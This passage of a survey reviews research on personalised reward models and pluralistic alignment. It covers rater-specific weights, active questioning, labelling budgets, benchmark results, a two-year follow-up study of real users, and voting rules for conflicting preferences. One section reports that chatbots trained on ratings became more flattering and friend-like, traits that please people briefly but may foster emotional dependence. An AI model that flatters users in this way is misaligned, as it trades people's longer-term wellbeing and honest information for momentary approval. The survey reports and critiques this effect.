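The method could find personal tastes that the researchers had planted in simulated people. When those tastes conflicted, one set of weights for everyone scored 52%, and personal weights scored 91%. But the researchers defined the tastes as directions in the frozen reward model's own features. That model learned from pooled judgements, and if it had already lost the details on which real people differ, the method would miss real tastes and still pass this test. Barreto and colleagues avoided this problem by training the whole network with raters kept apart. Running their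 version on Community Alignment would help show whether the features or the people explain the missing gain.

The experiments also showed a limitation of LoRe's weights, which can't be negative. If every basis reward ranks A above B, LoRe must predict that everyone prefers A. With one basis reward, it scored 51% on the simulated people, while the version that allowed negative weights scored 89%. LoRe needed two basis rewards to catch up, presumably because one could be the reverse of the other, which let it represent opposite tastes.

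### Choosing what to ask

If answering questions tries a new person's patience, the developer should ask the most informative ones first. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, assume that the features are already known, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Their program starts by treating every possible set of weights on these features as equally likely. It then looks for a pair of responses, A and B, where half of the possible sets of weights favour A and half favour B, so that either choice is inconsistent with half of them.

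After each answer, the program multiplies the probability of the half of the possibilities that fits the answer by 1 − γ and that of the other half by γ. With γ = 0.2, the two halves have probabilities of 80% and 20% after one answer, and later answers can reverse that. Discarding the half that doesn't fit would narrow the search fastest, since ten perfect halvings leave about one possibility in a thousand, but one mistaken answer could then rule out the person's true weights for good. Oh and colleagues prove that the estimate converges on the true weights, but tested the method only with simulated answers to comparisons.

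In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) ask everyone the same questions, from a fixed list of fewer than 100. GPT-4o reads the whole list, with its possible answers, and proposes 20 features, such as how playful an explanation is. A smaller language model scores every answer on each feature from 1 to 5, so the method has to fit only 20 weights for each person, one per feature. It then trains a chatbot for that person by repeatedly generating answers and favouring those with the highest weighted scores.

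This design doesn't need any other raters, because the features come from a language model's reading of the questions. The features are also readable, so a user could in principle check or correct their weights. Thonet and colleagues report that it did best overall among the methods they compared. Their test users were ten fantasy characters and eight combinations of stylistic preferences, and GPT-4o made all their choices. GPT-4o probably uses the features it can describe when it plays a user, which makes the test easier than it would be with people.

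### Dividing a labelling budget between people

Developers also have to decide whose judgements to pay for. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start from a situation in which a language model has guessed every person's choice on every pair, and the developer can afford to replace a fifth of the guesses with real answers. The value of asking person i about pair j is roughly

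$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M} \times w_i \times (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

Here s_ij is the expected error of the guess, which the program estimates by consulting three other language models, and M is the number of pairs per person. The weight w_i is higher for people the developer has decided to favour. U_i measures how accurately the data already represent the person, with 1 being perfect, and ε is a small constant. Setting ρ = 1 removes the last factor. With ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, the values the researchers used, a correction for someone with U_i = 0.77 counts 1.6 times as much as the same correction for someone with U_i = 0.87.

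For simulated people from Africa, real answers to a fifth of the questions raised the average of U from 0.82 to 0.90. When the program picked the questions at random, the average reached 0.86. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people and setting ρ to −5 raised that group's average from 0.90 to 0.94 and lowered the overall average by only 0.001. Favouring a group had larger drawbacks without the correction for poorly represented people. With ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a tenth of the people gave them over a third of the budget.

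Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the resulting data. On average across people, this method recovered 75% to 86% of the improvement that real answers to every question would have brought, both for people in the training data and for new ones. The developer's choice of whom to favour made little difference at this stage, and mattered less than how well the program found wrong guesses. On the two collections where the researchers varied that choice, the trained models' scores for known people changed by at most 0.13 points, while choosing questions by this method instead of at random added at least 0.37.

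These "real answers" came from a dataset of synthetic preferences. Thirteen human raters compared some of the trained models' responses and ranked this method's responses above those from random selection. However, they judged whether a response suited a described character, not whether they liked it themselves.

The bound of Barreto and colleagues implies that labels should be spread across many people to learn how they differ. The formula of Ding and colleagues instead concentrates labels on the people and questions where a language model guesses badly. A developer who wants to serve new users has reasons to do both, because the features must be learned from many people, but the people the language model predicts worst may have tastes that those features don't capture.

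### Tastes outside the shared features

A new person's weights can only recombine the features the model already has. If two answers have the same feature values, the model gives everyone a 50% chance of preferring either, however many comparisons a person supplies. The error is less obvious when the model has no feature for a person's taste but has one that correlates with it. Suppose Omar wants sources, which the model has no feature for, and detailed answers usually cite more of them. The model will learn that he likes detail, and a chatbot trained on that reward may give him detailed answers without sources.

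Barreto and colleagues say their model can adapt to people whose preferences the training data don't reflect. Their main experiment supports this only for new combinations of familiar tastes, because the raters and the new people all cared about the same 13 properties. The test that used reward models as users comes closer to testing adaptation to a new taste, since the scores of the model left out may depend on things that don't affect the others' scores.

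Learning the right features also depends on how the raters differ. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proves that a system can learn efficiently only if its users' weights vary enough to cover every direction of taste that could change which answer is best. The total reward lost to imperfect answers then stays below a fixed limit as the system learns, whereas without that variation it keeps growing for a wide class of learning methods. The theorem covers a fixed set of users who keep giving feedback, but the same problem affects new people. If all raters valued detail and warmth equally, their choices would depend only on the sum of the two, and training might produce a single feature for both. Omar picked the answer with the higher sum in nine of his 20 comparisons, so his weight on that feature would be log(9/11), or −0.20. Such a small weight would imply that he hardly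 cares about either quality, when he actually likes one and dislikes the other.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that a fixed set of reward models can adapt to unfamiliar tastes only through retraining or fine-tuning, which is slow and expensive. It favours a model that adjusts its rewards based on a few of the person's choices. Some evidence from simulated control tasks suggests that a method with fixed features can also handle unfamiliar tastes. Kalra and colleagues left out one kind of user during training and then gave their method 30 answers from that user. Even without raters' identities, the method predicted choices better than variational preference learning and led to better policies. Its features mostly describe how the recorded runs differ, so they can include differences that no training user cared about. Developers can also add features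 by hand, as Barreto and colleagues suggest for qualities such as safety and factual accuracy, but they first have to know which features are missing.

A feature can also be present but too broad. Suppose Ines always prefers blunt answers on medical questions and gentle answers on every other subject, but the model has only one feature for bluntness. If 40 of her 100 comparisons are medical, her best-fitting weight is log(40/60), or −0.41. The model will predict that she prefers gentle answers everywhere, and will be wrong about every medical pair. Another thousand comparisons in the same proportions would not change this weight. To represent her, the model needs a separate feature for bluntness in medical answers, which it is unlikely to learn unless some of the raters it was trained on also treat medicine differently from other subjects.

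## How the methods perform on simulated and real people

Researchers working on personal reward models mostly choose their own data and competing methods, which makes their gains hard to compare. Dong and colleagues ran the same tests on eight methods. Six are already familiar: an existing reward model with no further training, a pooled model, one model with the rater's identifier in the prompt, one model per person, the rater vectors of Li and colleagues, and variational preference learning. The seventh is group preference optimisation, which adapts to new users from a few examples. The eighth shows a language model the person's choices on the three most similar earlier questions.

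### Eight methods on three datasets

Only one of the three datasets, OpenAI's Reddit summaries, contains human judgements, and Dong and colleagues kept only the five raters who had labelled the most. In P-SOUPS, six simulated users hold opposing preferences about a response's expertise, informativeness and style. In PersonalLLM, eight public reward models serve as the users. At least one user dissents on every pair in P-SOUPS, on 87% of pairs in PersonalLLM and on 49% of the Reddit pairs.

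Dong and colleagues define how much personalisation could improve accuracy as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of people's choices, since no model can predict choices that people would not repeat. Simulated users are perfectly consistent. The Reddit data contain no repeated questions, so the raters' consistency cannot be measured directly, but the researchers doubt that human consistency exceeds 90%.

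With the largest training sets, the methods predicted users' choices with these accuracies:

| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Pooled | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Identifier in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| One model per person | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Rater vectors | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Variational preference learning | 62% | 74% | 64% |
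| Group preference optimisation | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Similar past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |

Training a separate model for each person is a simple but strong baseline. Given enough data, rater vectors beat it by two to six points, and on P-SOUPS they beat putting the rater's identifier in the prompt by 36 points. With only 1,000 training comparisons on P-SOUPS, however, separate models scored 74% and rater vectors 55%.

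On the Reddit summaries, all the methods except the prompt with past choices scored within nine points of one another, and only rater vectors beat a reward model that had never seen these raters. If the raters are 90% consistent, the room for personalisation is 26 points, as large as in PersonalLLM, but much of that gap has little to do with personal taste. The majority's label matches each of the five raters 81% to 87% of the time, so a perfect predictor of the majority would beat every method in the table without knowing who was judging. Those match rates are somewhat inflated because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. OpenAI had also trained its raters to judge summaries as its researchers did, which makes this dataset poorly suited to finding differences in taste.

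### One user against seven

The majority's label matches one of the PersonalLLM users only 33% of the time. This user is a reward model, so it disagrees with the majority more consistently than most people would. The pooled model predicted its choices with 35% accuracy, rater vectors with 57%, and its own separate model with 71%. Rater vectors did worse for this user than reversing every prediction of the pooled model, which would have given 65%, although they scored between 83% and 95% for the other seven users. A likely reason is that those seven users pull the shared network away from this user's preferences.

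Results for individual users also show failures that the average hides. Variational preference learning scored the same as the pooled model, to the percentage point, for all eight users. This would be expected if it had ignored its hidden vector, the collapse that Kim and Kim later described. Group preference optimisation reached 81% for the dissenter but only 46% and 49% for two other users.

### Learning how to adapt

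Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, train a small network on the task of adapting itself. A "group" can be a demographic group, a country or one person. Training works as follows:

1. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, x.
2. The program picks one training group and splits its n judgements at random into m examples and n − m test questions.
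3. A separate transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads the examples together with their scores, y, and predicts the scores of the test questions.
4. The program adjusts the transformer to predict better, then repeats the exercise with another group and another value of m.

The transformer learns to maximise

$$E_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; x_{1:m},\, y_{1:m}\big)\right]$$

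where g is the group. After practising on many groups, it can read a new person's examples and predict their other judgements without any change to its weights. It receives no information about the order of the examples, so shuffling them makes no difference.

The original experiments tested the method on opinion surveys, which asked multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics and religion, not on choices between chatbot responses. The method matched the distribution of answers on average 7.1% better than the best alternative for 22 American demographic groups and 8.4% better for 14 countries.

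Dong and colleagues tested it on new PersonalLLM users, with these accuracies:

| Comparisons from each new user | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Model of the most similar known user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model with further training | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Group preference optimisation | 83% | 85% | 85% |

Separate models with full data scored 85%, so 30 comparisons gave almost all of the benefit. But the researchers tested new users only on PersonalLLM. For known users, the same method did no better than chance on P-SOUPS and worse than the pooled model on the human raters, so the result may depend on how PersonalLLM's simulated users resemble one another.

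### The cost in safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax", a drop of up to 20% in safety and reasoning performance. They measured it with RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is agreed to be better. Before further training, their reward model ranked 92% of the safety pairs and 84% of the reasoning pairs correctly.

| Training data | Safety: pooled | Safety: one model per person | Reasoning: pooled | Reasoning: one model per person |
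|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 70% | 82% | 58% | 77% |
| PersonalLLM | 83% | 88% | 75% | 83% |
| Reddit summaries | 87% | 93% | 83% | 84% |

The pooled model lost more than the personal models on every dataset. Averaged over users, the personal models lost at most ten points, so the 20% presumably describes particular cases. The loss seems to come from further training on these preferences, whether or not the developer models users separately. A developer who trains a reward model on users' tastes has to check that it still prefers safe and correct answers. RewardBench tests only how a reward model ranks existing responses, so the table doesn't show how a chatbot trained on these rewards would behave.

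### What real people were asked to judge

Studies with real people need separate evidence for three claims: that a model predicts which existing answer a person will choose, that a chatbot trained with such predictions writes answers the person prefers, and that the person remains satisfied with the chatbot after the first impression. None of these would show that a system represents the range of opinion in a population, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026) treat as a different goal in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*.

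Much of the evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They asked each person to hold two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The best-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies per turn. All participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated only the replies to them, so PRISM can't show directly how two people would judge the same pair of replies.

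*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median participant made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, and 2,582 prompts have judgements from at least ten people.

The researchers also wanted raters to choose between more varied answers, because someone in mourning who would like religious comfort can't show it if all four answers are secular. In a survey of 15,000 people, preferences between hand-picked answers varied widely within every country, yet the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of them. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included one with traditional values 15% of the time on average. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked for four answers with diverse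 values at once. When models were trained on PRISM's prompts to adopt a chosen set of values, using such varied answers raised their win rates over the original model from close to 50% to about 70% to 90%. GPT-4o picked the preferred answers and judged the results in these training experiments, so they show what models can learn from the data but don't measure what people like.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that, when responses are equally accurate, real users differ most over links, emoji and tables. It estimates that 46% of users dislike emoji but only 9% prefer shorter responses. A pooled model can therefore suit most people on length, but it can't satisfy everyone on emoji.

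### Predicting real people's choices

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a test from choices that 723 PRISM participants and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, made themselves. The median person supplied 22 pairs of responses in PRISM and seven in Chatbot Arena. The researchers kept questions that seemed suited to personalisation and pairs on which five language models disagreed.

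Their own method, SynthesizeMe, asks a language model to guess why a person made each choice. It keeps the explanations that led to correct predictions, writes a description of the person from them, and adds the most informative of the person's past choices. The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| The same judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6% | 55.2% |
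| Group preference optimisation | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| Variational preference learning | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.7% | 62.7% |

A pooled reward model given no information about the person beat all the existing personal methods, but it had an advantage because it was trained on the unfiltered datasets, which included many people with too few choices for the other methods. In the last two rows, which make a fairer comparison, adding the description and examples raised accuracy by 1.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 1.6 on the other, both within the margin of error. SynthesizeMe did help when the judge was a language model without such training, so it may be useful to a developer who has no large collection of similar judgements.

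Another pooled model did about as well on PRISM, with 64.0% accuracy for 278 participants whose choices were not used in training (*PEBS*, 2026). It scored about three points higher than a much smaller model, a larger difference than any gain Ryan and colleagues got by adding personal information to a pooled reward model.

Too few choices per person or answers that are too similar could explain the weak results. Community Alignment has more choices per person and more varied answers, but Eldagla and colleagues gained almost nothing from personal adjustments there either, perhaps because their frozen, pooled reward model had already lost the relevant differences.

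A newer benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), reports much higher accuracies, but no user judged its answers. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of about five things that user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to each question that covered the list and one that avoided it, and five annotators confirmed that the responses differed in this way. Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate reward model, preferring the response that covered the list up to 75.9% of the time.

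Most of the models in this test, including Gemini, received no information about the user. They could beat 50% only because the intended response was often better by general standards. Annotators rated it 0.3 to 0.7 points higher out of five on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The benchmark therefore measures general quality as well as personal fit. Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues added users' past questions directly to the prompt, but recovered when a second model first turned those questions into a list of likely wishes. Variational preference learning and group preference optimisation beat a pooled model of the same size by roughly six to ten points in two of the three subject areas. But the researchers had to alter both methods because there was only one question per user, so the lead may not come from information about the user.

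Even an accurate reward model may not improve answers. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses and to train a small chatbot, then compared the quality of the resulting answers with the reward models' benchmark accuracy. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37. With only six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

### Asking the same people again

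The best test of whether personal training improves a chatbot's answers comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, who invited PRISM's participants back after two years. The 530 who returned, from 52 countries, compared four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- the original Llama 3.1 8B
- the same model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together
- a version with a rater vector for each participant, following Li and colleagues
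- an untrained Llama model with a written profile of the participant in its prompt

Each participant wrote an opening message, picked the best of the four chatbots' replies, talked to all four and then rated them from 0 to 100. They did this for four kinds of conversation. They also said how much they would pay for each chatbot per week, though they did not actually pay.

| Chatbot | First reply chosen | Rating compared with original | Weekly payment compared with original |
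|---|---|---|---|
| Rater vectors | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | – | – |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on human ratings clearly helped, but modelling each rater separately added only 1.5 points, about a quarter of the total improvement. The 1.5-point gain was statistically significant for ratings but not for first choices, final rankings or payments. If people had chosen only between the personal and pooled chatbots' replies, they would have picked the personal one about 53% of the time. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o play PRISM participants, their personal models won 62% to 66% of the time, with ties counted as wins.

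Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already personalise to some extent, because people's questions reveal something about them. If religious people ask more questions about faith, the pooled model can learn what they like from the subject alone. The vectors may also have captured little from the old ratings, because participants had given few of them, and only for replies of at most about 50 words. Participants' tastes had probably not changed much, since 92% agreed that what they wrote in 2023 about how an AI should behave still described their preferences.

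The experiment didn't include a chatbot with another participant's vector, so it doesn't establish that the 1.5 points came from matching the vector to the person. Participants in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) preferred an assistant's personalised replies in 62% of comparisons, even though the assistant had tailored them to invented characters rather than to the participants. People can evidently prefer a personalised system for reasons unrelated to how well it fits them.

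The poor result for written profiles may not apply to stronger models, because the prompts were simple, the models were small by current standards, and their replies were the shortest of the four. But Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, also found little benefit with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They inferred facts about 50 real users from 550 conversations (about 11 conversations per user) and had five models answer new questions with and without the relevant facts. Three annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be either worse than the generic ones or tied with them. Overall, they rated personalised answers slightly better than generic ones for the best models and slightly worse for two open models.

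The users never saw these answers, and the annotators agreed with one another only modestly. The annotators judged whether an answer looked well suited to a described person, and the researchers say the user should ideally be the judge. The study gives better evidence about why profiles fail. Annotators considered about 20% of the facts relevant to a given question, while the language models considered 40% to 60% relevant. For example, a model that knows a user is creative may try to work creativity into a plain factual answer.

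### Simulated users as judges

Kirk and colleagues repeated their whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o ranked the four chatbots in the same order as people did overall when it held its own conversations, but it put the pooled chatbot ahead of the personal one when it read the participants' real conversations. Simulation thus recovered the large differences between chatbots but was unreliable about the small difference between the pooled and personal ones, which is the comparison that matters here.

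GPT-4o did much worse for individuals. It identified a participant's favourite chatbot 40% of the time when given the transcripts and 32% of the time after its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants weren't perfectly consistent either, ranking their highest-rated chatbot first in 69% of trials. GPT-4o also strongly favoured whichever chatbot was listed first. After its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot best 45% of the time and the last one 7%. The researchers used a simple role-playing prompt, and more elaborate simulators may do better.

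Other comparisons also find that simulated users behave differently from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators and reports that the simulators were too cooperative and gave more positive feedback. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between the behavior of real users and that of 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. A simulated user also tends to follow its description closely, so a method that recovers the description will look better than it would with a person.

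### Preference and satisfaction

The ratings in PRISM-X are the most direct evidence that people were satisfied with a chatbot trained on their own judgements, but each rating followed only a few minutes of conversation. Participants also favoured some qualities that may not serve them well, such as length. For every extra 100 characters in the first reply, the odds that participants chose it rose by a factor of 1.57, and both trained chatbots wrote longer replies than the original. After the researchers adjusted for length, the rater-vector chatbot still had a significant lead over the original, while the pooled chatbot's lead shrank more.

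Training on ratings also made the chatbots more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, by about half a point on a ten-point scale. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of these traits, even at equal length, though they valued specific, concrete content more. Kirk and colleagues worry that these traits please people in a short test but harm them later, for instance by encouraging emotional dependence. A chatbot that fits someone's ratings more closely could increase this harm.

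Ratings imperfectly measure even the quality people are asked to judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews evidence that people overestimate how factual assertive responses are and prefer responses that agree with them. A language model can't easily substitute for the user either. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), real users examined research reports tailored to them, and four language models tried to predict what the users would like. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

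Measuring satisfaction over time requires longer studies. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a language model for advice every day for five days. Some used an ordinary model, and others used one that drew on their earlier conversations or on a survey they had completed. People with the personalised models came to differ from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. The personalised models used stored information rather than rewards learned from each person's choices. No comparable trial yet exists for rater-specific reward models.

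## Combining predicted judgements when people conflict

Even if a model predicts everyone's judgement perfectly, a developer still has to decide what to do when people who disagree must share one answer. Suppose the model has correctly predicted how five people would score three possible answers from 0 to 10:

| Answer | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
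| X | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Z | 9 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 2 |

Three of the five raters prefer X to both alternatives, so X wins a majority vote. A pooled reward model, which follows the Borda count, would also choose X. Z has the highest mean score, and Y wins under the max-min rule, which ranks each answer by its lowest score. Better predictions would not resolve this disagreement between the rules, because they all start from the same correct scores.

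Choosing Y instead of Z costs only 0.4 points on average, but max-min can be far more expensive. If a change raised 99 people from 5 to 10 and lowered one person from 5 to 4.9, the max-min rule would reject it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, give a formula that covers the whole range between the two rules:

$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

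Here s_i is person i's score and n is the number of people. With α = 0 the formula gives the mean. Low scores count for more as α rises, and in the limit only the lowest score matters. In the example, Z wins when α is below about 0.35, and Y wins above that. The scores don't determine the right value of α.

### Comparing one person's score with another's

Sorensen and colleagues warn that people's reported scores may not share a scale. Suppose person 4 uses only the lower half of the scale and scores the answers 0, 3 and 4.5. Z's mean falls to 5.3, and X now wins with 6.0, although nobody's opinion has changed. The max-min rule, unlike the mean, is sensitive to one person marking every answer lower by the same amount. If person 1 marked every answer ten points lower, each mean would fall by two points and Z would still have the highest. But person 1's score for every answer would now be the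 lowest or tied for lowest, so the max-min rule would choose X, person 1's favourite.

| Rule | What it uses | What it assumes about different people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Which answer each person prefers | Nothing, but every preference counts equally |
| Mean | How much each person gains or loses | A point is worth the same to everyone |
| Max-min | How well off each person is | The same score means the same thing for everyone |

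Reward models trained on comparisons make this harder. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards doesn't change their predicted choices, so the data don't determine where that person's zero lies. The size of the gaps between rewards reflects how consistently the person chooses. Someone who picks A over B 95% of the time has a reward gap of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Two people who each pick B 75% of the time have gaps of 1.10 in the other direction, or 2.20 together. A therefore appears to have the higher average reward, and one consistent person outweighs two less consistent people, whether or not that person cares more. Halpern and colleagues mention response time as a possible source of better information, since it can reveal something about how strongly people feel.

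People may also exaggerate if they know how a developer will use their scores. If person 3 gave Z a 0 instead of a 2, Z's mean would fall to 5.8 and X, person 3's favourite, would win. Conitzer and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone who thinks an answer deserves a 3 rates it 0 to offset two ratings of 6. This lowers the mean from 5 to 4 but leaves the median at 6. Using the median removes the incentive to exaggerate for people who only want the combined rating to be close to their own. But under every reasonable voting rule, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

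### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the max-min rule to groups of raters. They first prove that a reward model fitted to pooled data can't match every group. Let φ* be the weights of the pooled reward model, φ_u the weights that fit group u alone, and η_u the group's share of the population. Then

$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

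where ε measures how far the group's choices stand out from those of other groups, and D limits the size of the numbers that describe a response. With two groups split 80–20, ε is the same for both, so the minimum mismatch is four times as large for the minority. A second theorem extends this to the policy. A distinctive group always loses some reward when the developer trains on the pooled reward instead of the group's own, and the minimum loss grows as the group gets smaller.

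The problem is less general than the paper suggests when it calls this an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward. The theorem compares the policy with each group's ideal, and no shared policy, including one trained with max-min, can be ideal for two groups that want different things. If the policy can take any form, the max-min policy is also the best policy for a single reward that is a weighted average of the groups' rewards. The problem with the pooled reward is therefore how it weights the groups.

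Their method finds the groups from the raters' choices:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. For each rater, multiply together the probabilities that a model gives to the rater's actual choices. Assign the rater to the model with the highest product.
3. Retrain each model on the comparisons made by its raters, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.
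4. Find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy, train the policy a little towards that group's reward, and repeat.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit models when nobody knows who belongs to which group. If one model gives a rater's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the product is 0.34. If the other gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.18, and the rater joins the first group. Step 4 aims for the policy

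$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \Big[\min_u\, E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Each rater belongs entirely to one group, so Ines, who wants blunt answers about medicine and gentle ones elsewhere, would join one group even if she agreed with another on medical questions. A minority without its own reward model gets no protection, and a cluster of careless raters would get as much protection as any other group. Step 4 compares rewards between groups, so its result depends on where each group's reward scale has its zero. Measuring each group's reward relative to the starting model's answers would give the groups a common zero but not a common scale.

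The first experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. Eighty per cent of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced positive, short ones. The two groups barely conflicted, because each was largely indifferent to what the other wanted. The experiment shows that pooled training can leave a minority's wishes unmet even when meeting them would barely affect the majority.

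The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing three pairs of groups with different tastes. The table shows the pooled reward model's accuracy for one pair, and how often each trained chatbot's answers beat the original model's, averaged over the three pairs:

| Training | Reward accuracy: larger group | Reward accuracy: smaller group | Win rate: larger group | Win rate: smaller group |
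|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, groups equal | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled, 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Max-min, groups equal | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

At a 10 to 1 ratio of majority to minority, the pooled reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than random guessing. The clustering placed every rater in the right group after four rounds. But the max-min model learned from equal groups, so the fairest comparison is with the first row, which it beats by 1.4 points for one group and 4.3 for the other. GPT-4 judged answers to only 50 prompts per group, so chance alone could shift these averages by about eight points.

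These groups agreed on some choices. The pooled reward model averaged 68.6% accuracy across the two groups when they were equal, and it could not have averaged more than 50% if they had always made opposite choices. If both groups judged the same pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37% of them.

### Answering in proportion to support

Kim and colleagues let the policy vary its answers, so that each appears roughly as often as people rank it first, instead of looking for one answer that everybody can accept. The simplest way to do this would be to draw a person at random and give that person's favourite. But the developer would need to know what share of people rank each answer first, and pairwise results don't determine this.

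They do set an upper limit, however. Anyone who ranks an answer first also prefers it to every rival, so its share of first choices can't exceed its worst head-to-head result, u. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to that limit:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}, \qquad u_i = \min_{y \ne y_i} P(y_i \succ y)$$

In the five-person example, u is 0.6 for X and 0.4 for both Y and Z. The policy therefore gives X 43% of the time and the others 29% each, although 60% of people rank X first and 20% rank each of the others first. X gets 71% of its proportional share. With ten possible answers, no method that relies on pairwise results can guarantee every answer more than a fifth of its proportional share.

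The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting. If person 4 pretended to prefer X to Y, the probability of their favourite, Z, would rise from 29% to 33%, the most the paper's bound allows. But the probability of X would rise to 50%, and person 4's average score would fall from 4.3 to 4.0.

This rule doesn't require comparing people's scores, but it uses only their first choices. Person 5 would average 2 points under it, compared with 5 if the system always chose Y. Fewer people would also get their favourite answer than under majority rule. With two answers and a 60–40 split, the share falls from 60% to an average of 52%. Sorensen and colleagues add that a system that reproduces the spread of opinion will sometimes express harmful views if enough people hold them. In moderation, a proportional rule would remove some comments and keep identical ones.

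Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every first choice some chance of being chosen and always choose an answer that beats each alternative by majority. Their method includes a setting that shifts gradually between these two aims. In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred standard RLHF's choice to a random film 78% of the time, but some people's favourites had no chance of being chosen. People preferred the proportional policy's choice to a random film 60% of the time, and every film received at least 49% of its proportional share.

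The results on a language model were mixed. When GPT-4.1 supplied preferences about style, the smallest proportional share was 50%, compared with 38% for direct preference optimization, and the two methods had similar win rates. On invented questions about favourite colours, the smallest share rose only from zero to 9%, while the win rate fell from 86% to 62%.

### Shared decisions and private answers

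Casper and colleagues claim that no method can align one AI system to groups in conflict. This is plainly true for some shared decisions, such as whether to remove a comment for everyone. Max-min doesn't avoid the problem, and it can produce odd results when there are only two options. If each group gains 1 point when it gets its way and loses 1 when it doesn't, max-min over groups would keep half of the disputed comments, even if 99% of people wanted to keep them all.

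The claim is less convincing when more options are available. In the five-person example, people disagree about the best answer, but all rate Y at least 5. A chatbot can often go further by including several views in one response, such as both dates for Malaysia's independence. Halpern and colleagues list other possibilities, such as showing several answers side by side or writing a statement that most people accept. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that doing this badly creates false balance.

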